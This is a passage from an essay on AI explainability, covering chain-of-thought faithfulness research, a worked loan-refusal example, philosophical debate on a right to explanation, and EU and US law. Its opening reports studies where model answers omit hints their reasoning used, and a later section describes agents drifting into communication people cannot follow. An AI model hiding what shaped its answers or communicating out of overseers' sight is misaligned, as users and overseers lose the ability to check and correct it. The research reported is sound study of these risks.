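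*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 model answers that hints had influenced. The models first wrote a long working text, usually called thinking, and then a shorter answer for the user. In 55.4 percent of cases, the thinking mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4 percent of cases, neither did in 11.8 percent, and only the answer did in 0.5 percent.

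A user who read only the answers would therefore have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases, while one who also read the thinking would have found it mentioned in about 88 percent. This is a good reason to let people see the thinking, at least when they are investigating a mistake. But the 88 percent may be an overestimate, because the study searched the thinking for keywords. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns that such searches can mislead, since a model may mention a hint only to compare it with a finished answer, without acknowledging that the hint had any influence.

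The same paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it does not mention the hint, which is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this could happen. A hint may slightly bias many steps of the reasoning without ever appearing in it. The written steps may then really lead to the answer, although the model would have written different steps without the hint. The researchers repeatedly have the model continue its reasoning from different points to see where the hint begins to change its answers.

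An employee who knows which supplier her manager prefers may look harder for that supplier's strengths, and then give an honest list of reasons that doesn't mention the manager. Those reasons did lead to her recommendation, but anyone deciding whether to rely on it would want to know about the manager's preference. Likewise, a user has reason to worry when a model's explanation omits a hint it was given, even if every step the model wrote contributed to its answer.

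Researchers plant the hints in these tests themselves, so they know what to look for, but they cannot use this method to find influences nobody has thought of. A model that reports planted hints may still leave out other influences. The results also do not show how often stated reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use, where there may be no misleading hint.

### Which step fails

An explanation may fail to help because it misdescribes how the system reached its output, because people do not understand it, or because they cannot use it to check the case in front of them. Developers can test for each problem. They can change whatever the explanation cites and see whether the output changes. They can ask users to predict the system's output for a new case, which is better than asking whether they understand, since people often overrate their understanding. And they can deliberately include some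 wrong advice and compare how often people catch it with and without the explanation.

In the apartment experiments, the explanation was completely faithful because people saw the model's own calculation. Those who saw the two-feature version also understood it well enough to predict its output. But they did not notice that the apartment was one the calculation would get wrong. A short note about the layout helped them more than the calculation did.

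The used-car experiment did not measure whether the explanations were faithful or whether buyers understood them, so the explanations may have been unfaithful or misunderstood. But even a perfectly faithful explanation would not have told buyers what similar cars sold for. The experiments on people suggest that checking is often the step that fails, and that clearer or more faithful explanations will not be enough if people still have nothing to compare them with.

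How much faithfulness matters depends on what someone uses the explanation for. The pupil can accept that 8,633 is not prime once she has multiplied 89 by 97, even if the system guessed the answer and found the factors afterwards. But if she takes the factors as evidence that the system always looks for them before it answers, she may trust it the next time it calls a number prime, even though it may be guessing again.

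## Whether explanations should be required

Seeing an explanation seldom makes people better at spotting a system's mistakes. Legislators may still want to require explanations for other reasons, such as giving people a fair chance to dispute a decision. Whether they should do so depends on the kind of explanation, because there are at least four ways to "explain" a decision.

### Four answers to a refused loan

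Suppose a bank refuses Maria a loan because of a computer's score. The score depends on her income i and her debts d, both in thousands of euros, and on the number m of payments she has missed in the last two years:

score = 280 + 2i − 3d − 60m

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 320. Maria earns 38,000 euros, owes 11,000 and has one missed payment on her record, so she scores 263.

If Maria asks for an explanation, the bank could tell her how the system works in general by showing her the formula and the cut-off. She could then work out anybody's score, but the formula would help her much less if it had a million terms.

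The bank could instead tell Maria why she got this score, which requires comparing her with other applicants. Suppose applicants who only just pass earn an average of 41,000 euros, owe an average of 10,000 and have missed an average of 0.2 payments, which gives them 320 points. Compared with them, Maria loses 6 points for her income, 3 for her debts and 48 for her missed payment.

It could also tell her what would have changed the result. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 323 and got the loan. Paying off all her debts would have added 33 points, which is not enough. She would have had to earn 66,500 euros to make up the difference through income alone. The bank can give this kind of answer by running its system again with different figures, even if nobody understands the system.

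Finally, the bank could give Maria evidence that the score predicts repayment well. Suppose it used to lend to people with scores like hers, and 240 out of 2,000 (12 percent) failed to repay. If the bank gains 600 euros when a customer repays and loses 5,400 when a customer doesn't, lending is profitable only if fewer than 10 percent fail to repay. The bank therefore had a good reason to refuse people with Maria's score.

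Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. The evidence about 2,000 past borrowers cannot reveal this, and the score could predict well even if one record in fifty contained such a mistake. Maria could detect the mistake from the formula only if she also saw the figures the bank had entered. But if the bank tells her that the missed payment decided the outcome, she will know that something is wrong.

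### Who needs which answer

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, also uses the example of a loan to argue that the explanation a person needs depends on what they do with the system. He takes four questions about a system from David Marr, who studied vision: what it does, and why, how and where it does it.

The bank clerk who enters Maria's details needs to know what the system does, including that her date of birth must be entered with the year first. The colleague who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. Zednik counts this as a question about why, because it asks what feature of the world the number corresponds to. An inspector asks the same kind of question when she checks whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk, and so does an applicant who wants to know whether her low income counted against her. These people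 learn more by studying the world the system was trained on than by looking inside the system.

Developers have to look inside a system because they need to know how it works to change it. In Zednik's example, a network has combined several facts into something like the category "foolhardy", and applies it to an applicant who once fell for a fraudulent investment scheme. A developer who finds this category can try to correct it. Questions about where the system runs matter mostly to engineers who maintain the hardware, though an applicant may also want to know which country's laws protect her data.

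Zednik's scheme explains why publishing the code would do little for Maria, but he is less convincing about what she may ask for. He thinks applicants should be allowed to learn which factors counted but not how the system calculates with them, because the applicant owns the data and the company owns the processes. Ownership explains why a company wants to keep its formula secret. But Maria cannot know that paying off her debts would be useless unless someone tells her roughly how much debts count.

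His questions also concern performance only indirectly. An inspector may learn that a system follows a real pattern without learning how often it is wrong.

### Finding mistakes and contesting decisions

Maria's case suggests a simple argument for a duty to explain:

1. Systems sometimes make mistakes about particular people.
2. Some of these mistakes come to light only if the person affected learns what counted against her.
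3. People should be able to get serious mistakes about them corrected.
4. Therefore, whoever uses a system to make serious decisions should tell people what counted against them.

This argument is strong, but it supports only a duty to give reasons, not a duty to understand the system's inner workings. It also doesn't cover faults that the people affected cannot recognise. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. Passengers could see that the car had slowed, but developers had to find the cause and correct it.

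Kate Vredenburgh argues for a broader duty in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what crime he is accused of, and compares him with schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009 the city introduced a complex, secret model to evaluate teachers and used its results to help decide whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

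Vredenburgh's argument runs as follows:

1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put their interests to those who have power over them, to plan their lives around the rules and to get mistakes corrected.
2. Institutions that people cannot realistically avoid are fair and legitimate only if people can do these things.
3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives.
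4. Explanations do not cost too much.
5. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

An opponent could reject the third premise on the ground that evidence of wrongdoing may be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. Nobody explained why, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint.

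Vredenburgh replies that most people in Kyle's position don't have a father who is a lawyer. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer used the score to measure trustworthiness, let alone that the score may be a poor measure of it. She needs to know both the rule and the reasons for it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks applicants can manage with bare facts, but a weaker one to the suggestion that a public inspector should look for discrimination for them. An inspector who compares thousands of results may protect Kyle better than a letter of explanation. Vredenburgh partly accepts the need for expertise, since she wants people to have free help from experts.

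The fourth premise faces a dilemma. Explanations that people can follow may leave out what matters in their case, detailed ones may be too hard to use, and writing a suitable one for each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh answers that institutions need only describe their rules at a high level. If a program is opaque, they can build a simpler model that imitates it and explain that model's rules. She calls such explanations possible and cheap, but the simpler model's rules may misdescribe the decision someone wants to contest.

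She also wants people to learn what generally leads to the outcomes that the rules reward, which differs from learning what would have changed a score. Maria could raise her score by clearing her recorded debts with a private loan from her brother, without becoming any better able to repay the bank. Knowing what makes people better able to repay would be more useful for planning her finances.

Other philosophers reject the conclusion. *No right to an explanation* holds that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Maria's case is probably among the hardest for this view, because the bank could easily name the missed payment and she could lose the loan if it doesn't.

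### Keeping someone responsible

An explanation may also help the person who makes the decision. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the main purpose of requiring explicable AI is to preserve meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Someone who knows why a system produced an output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it.

The argument's three premises are that a person is responsible for a decision only if she controls it, that she controls a decision made with a system's help only if she can judge the system's reasons, and that she can judge those reasons only if she knows them. The second premise is too strong. A loan officer can read Maria's application, call Maria's previous lender and reach her own decision. The officer can then give her own reasons for that decision, even if she does not know what produced the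 score.

Buijsman recommends arranging work so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. The system may support their judgement, but it should not largely replace it and leave them only to check its outputs.

If a bank officer has two minutes for each application and agrees with the system's score 99 times in 100, she may be inventing her reasons afterwards. The bank could check by sometimes withholding the score and seeing whether she decides differently.

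The people who chose a system are also responsible for how they use it. The Post Office's managers were accountable for prosecuting people based on Horizon's figures, whether or not any of them could have read its code.

### Keeping AI intelligible enough to govern

Some researchers worry more about whether people will be able to oversee AI at all than about single decisions. In a 2026 editorial reported by TechRadar, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West warn that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) may drift away from language and reasoning that people can follow as the agents communicate more with one another. The agents' behaviour might remain coherent among themselves while becoming harder for people to interpret, which Horvitz and West call "interactional opacity".

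They recommend that researchers study groups of interacting agents and encourage forms of communication that people can still understand. They also want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine.

The case for requiring explanations seems to depend on three premises: people can govern AI only if they understand it well enough to correct it, AI may become too hard to understand, and keeping it intelligible now is easier than making it so later. The first is only partly true, because a government can ban a chemical that no one understands. But a ban is a crude form of control, and people who want to keep using something and correct its faults need to know more about it. The second premise is a forecast, and even if it is right, readable messages will not be enough, because the reasoning a model writes out can omit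 what influenced its answer.

Governments and companies also use opaque systems to exercise power over people. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises Seth Lazar's argument that the public must be able to know how such power works and challenge it if necessary. Opaque systems may make this impossible.

These arguments support a duty on developers and institutions, similar to Husserl's demand that scientists keep their methods open to insight. But they do not show that a bank has a duty to explain its software to every applicant.

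### What using a system does to its users

Khalili argues that opaque AI can also harm the character of the people who use it. His argument, in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies* (Khalili, 2023), is:

1. Opaque AI suits users who do not care about understanding decisions that influence their lives.
2. People who do not care about this fail to realise their moral capacity.
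3. Therefore, opaque AI suits people who fail to realise their moral capacity, and is inappropriate for people who want to realise it.

Khalili supports the first premise by arguing that any technology works well only if people behave in ways that suit it. Opaque AI works most smoothly when nobody asks for reasons it cannot give, so it discourages users from asking. For the second premise, he draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose list of virtues includes the ability to notice and understand what matters morally in a situation. He thinks people cannot be just, honest or caring without this ability.

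The last step of the argument doesn't follow, because a tool can suit both careless and careful people. A doctor can use an opaque program to read scans and still think hard about what a diagnosis means for her patient. Khalili's position is easier to defend if he claims only that such tools tend to make people less careful. But that is a claim about how people change, and he supports it with theories of technology rather than studies of users.

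Khalili's positive proposal is more useful. He says that users of AI need what he calls a qualitative understanding of how using the system affects people's lives, but need not understand its computations, just as people can use cars and screens without knowing how they work. One of his examples is a plan by Iran's science ministry to use AI in recruiting university staff. An official said this would prevent arbitrary judgements, but Khalili argues that applicants must be able to learn the criteria and assess whether they are fair.

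An officer at Maria's bank could memorize the formula without having this kind of understanding. With a little arithmetic, she could work out that it excludes anyone with one missed payment who earns less than 50,000 euros, even if they have no debts. Some of these people may then turn to lenders who charge far more. The officer would not learn this from any of the four answers to Maria, yet it is directly relevant to whether the bank should use the score.

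### Whether good results are enough

Opponents of a duty to explain usually argue that accurate systems lead to better results. London makes this argument for medicine. According to Buijsman, Maya Krishnan extends it by arguing that people can achieve the aims they have in seeking explanations by other means. In Krishnan's view, a reliable system is enough to justify believing an output, and to prevent discrimination, people can compare results across groups and correct the model without explaining how it works.

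Suppose a bank uses a model that approves 70 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent from another. An auditor can see this difference without knowing how the model works. But to know whether it is unfair, she needs to know how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, and the bank has no record of that because it never lent to them. The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but this would cost money. If the auditor could see the reasons for the refusals, she might notice much sooner that the model was using irrelevant information.

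Krishnan's reply about discrimination therefore works best when somebody can observe how the rejected cases would have turned out. It doesn't help Maria, whose bank may treat every group equally well and still have confused her with someone else.

Buijsman objects that an accurate system may not lead to accurate decisions, because people decide how to use its output. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from a system that was right 86 percent of the time. They were right 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for people without help. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with a system that was right 85 percent of the time put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was right 75 percent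 of the time.

These results show that a system's accuracy is not enough to decide whether people should use it. They are weaker evidence for requiring explanations, which seldom help people spot bad advice. They better support Buijsman's proposal to change what people do with the system.

Robbins argues that a principle requiring explicable AI is misdirected. Nobody expects a person to explain every decision, only those that call for an explanation, such as refusing a loan. A weather forecast doesn't call for one. He concludes that people should not leave loan decisions to opaque machine learning, but can use it freely where no explanation is necessary.

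He also objects to the principle because an explanation is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, he says, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

The catch is less serious than Robbins thinks, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight to give them. Maria's bank may know that it can consider income, debts and missed payments, and still need data on past borrowers to work out that a missed payment should lower a score by 60 points. People can also recognise unacceptable considerations without a complete list of acceptable ones. If Maria learned from an explanation that the bank had counted her star sign, she would have good reason to object.

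### A stricter standard for machines than for people

People can't fully explain how they reach their own decisions either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether it is a double standard to demand more of algorithms. When a judge explains a sentence, she cites facts, aims and principles, and nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain. They argued that people should expect the same sort of explanation from an algorithm, not a more detailed account of its workings.

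Peters (2024) makes a similar point about science in *Living with Uncertainty*, replying to Inkeri Koskinen's argument that scientists can publish everything others need to evaluate a conclusion. Peters argues that they cannot if this includes an accurate account of the mental processes that led to the conclusion. When scientists classify things by eye, irrelevant features can influence them without their knowledge, yet their colleagues reasonably trust them. If scientists need not publish such an account, it is hard to see why we should always demand one from a machine.

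In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and his colleagues by defending a double standard for two kinds of situation. They drew conclusions for automated transport in particular.

There is good reason to hold models to a stricter standard than people in at least some cases. A single faulty model may harm applicants at every branch of every bank that uses it, whereas a prejudiced loan officer harms the people whose applications she reads.

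A machine may also be able to meet a stricter standard more easily than a person can. A bank can rerun a fixed program on Maria's application with the missed payment removed, as often as it likes, but it cannot ask an officer to forget the original application and judge it again. It would be odd to let the bank withhold the result merely because an officer could not have provided it.

None of this shows that every standard should be stricter. Requiring that someone be able to trace every step inside the network would rule out many systems without helping Maria much. The comparison with people is most useful as a warning against such requirements.

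### Models that people can read from the start

Besides explaining an opaque system or using it without an explanation, people can choose a model they can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that they should do this for serious decisions instead of using opaque models.

She objects to explaining opaque models afterwards because the explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would do everything the opaque model did, and nobody would need the opaque model. Suppose a bank explains its network with a simpler model that gives the same verdict for 90 percent of applicants. The explanation is wrong for the other 10 percent. Even where the two models agree, they may be using different factors. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu report the related criticism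 that such methods merely rationalise decisions.

Rudin also denies that a readable model generally has to be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a secret formula to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Rudin and her colleagues produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a county in Florida.

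Anyone who reads this model can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object. Being readable allows people to argue about whether the rule is fair, but doesn't make it fair.

One example does not show that a readable model is always available. Predicting arrests from a few facts about age and past offences is very different from recognising a tumour in a scan made up of millions of pixels. But Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which is evidence against assuming that opaque models are always more accurate.

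Rudin's more modest proposal avoids this uncertainty. Organisations that introduce an opaque model would have to report how accurate a readable one would be. If Maria's bank found that a readable model made 5 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, it would have to say why avoiding those mistakes was worth the loss of clear reasons. A hospital would have a good justification if it found that the readable model missed many more tumours.

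In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote holds that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may prevent the models from working on new patients, or doctors and machines from deciding well together. By this standard, a readable model is not automatically better, as the apartment experiments showed.

### What the law requires

Most laws on the subject require less than the strongest arguments for explanation suggest. Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

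The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the disagreement in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a description of every step would not suffice. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

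This is close to the third answer Maria's bank could give. The Court also held that a company claiming the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. That limits the argument from ownership that Zednik found compelling.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit. Article 13 requires developers to design such systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Developers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, and override it.

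Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to an explanation if a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 can apply when a person made the final decision with the system's help.

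The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Articles 13 and 14 now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so people may find it hard to use before those dates.

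Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal, and must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, but under the official commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

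In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that these rules apply no matter how complex the lender's algorithm is. The bureau can withdraw its guidance, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act itself.

| Rule | Who must be able to know | What they must be able to know | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | How the procedure used her data to reach the result | Reasons and a general account |
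| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Its accuracy and limits, and how to interpret its output | Mainly evidence of performance |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing it | What it can and cannot do, and when to override it | Practical understanding |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Reasons |
| US credit law | The refused applicant | The specific main reasons | Reasons |

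An American lender could tell Maria only that she had missed a payment. That would leave out the 60 points, but it would be enough to make her check her credit record and find the mistake. European law may entitle her to a fuller answer, but she has to ask for it. Robbins points out that someone wrongly refused a loan may not know there was an error, and so may have no reason to ask. Lenders could avoid this problem by sending their reasons with every refusal.

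Neither set of rules requires the bank to tell Maria how often people with her score repay. She might want to know this if she thinks the cut-off is unreasonable, but a regulator is better placed to check the figures. None of these rules requires anyone to trace every step from the bank's data to its decision. Article 14 comes closest to requiring understanding, but it mainly requires that the people in charge know what the system can do and when they should stop relying on it.
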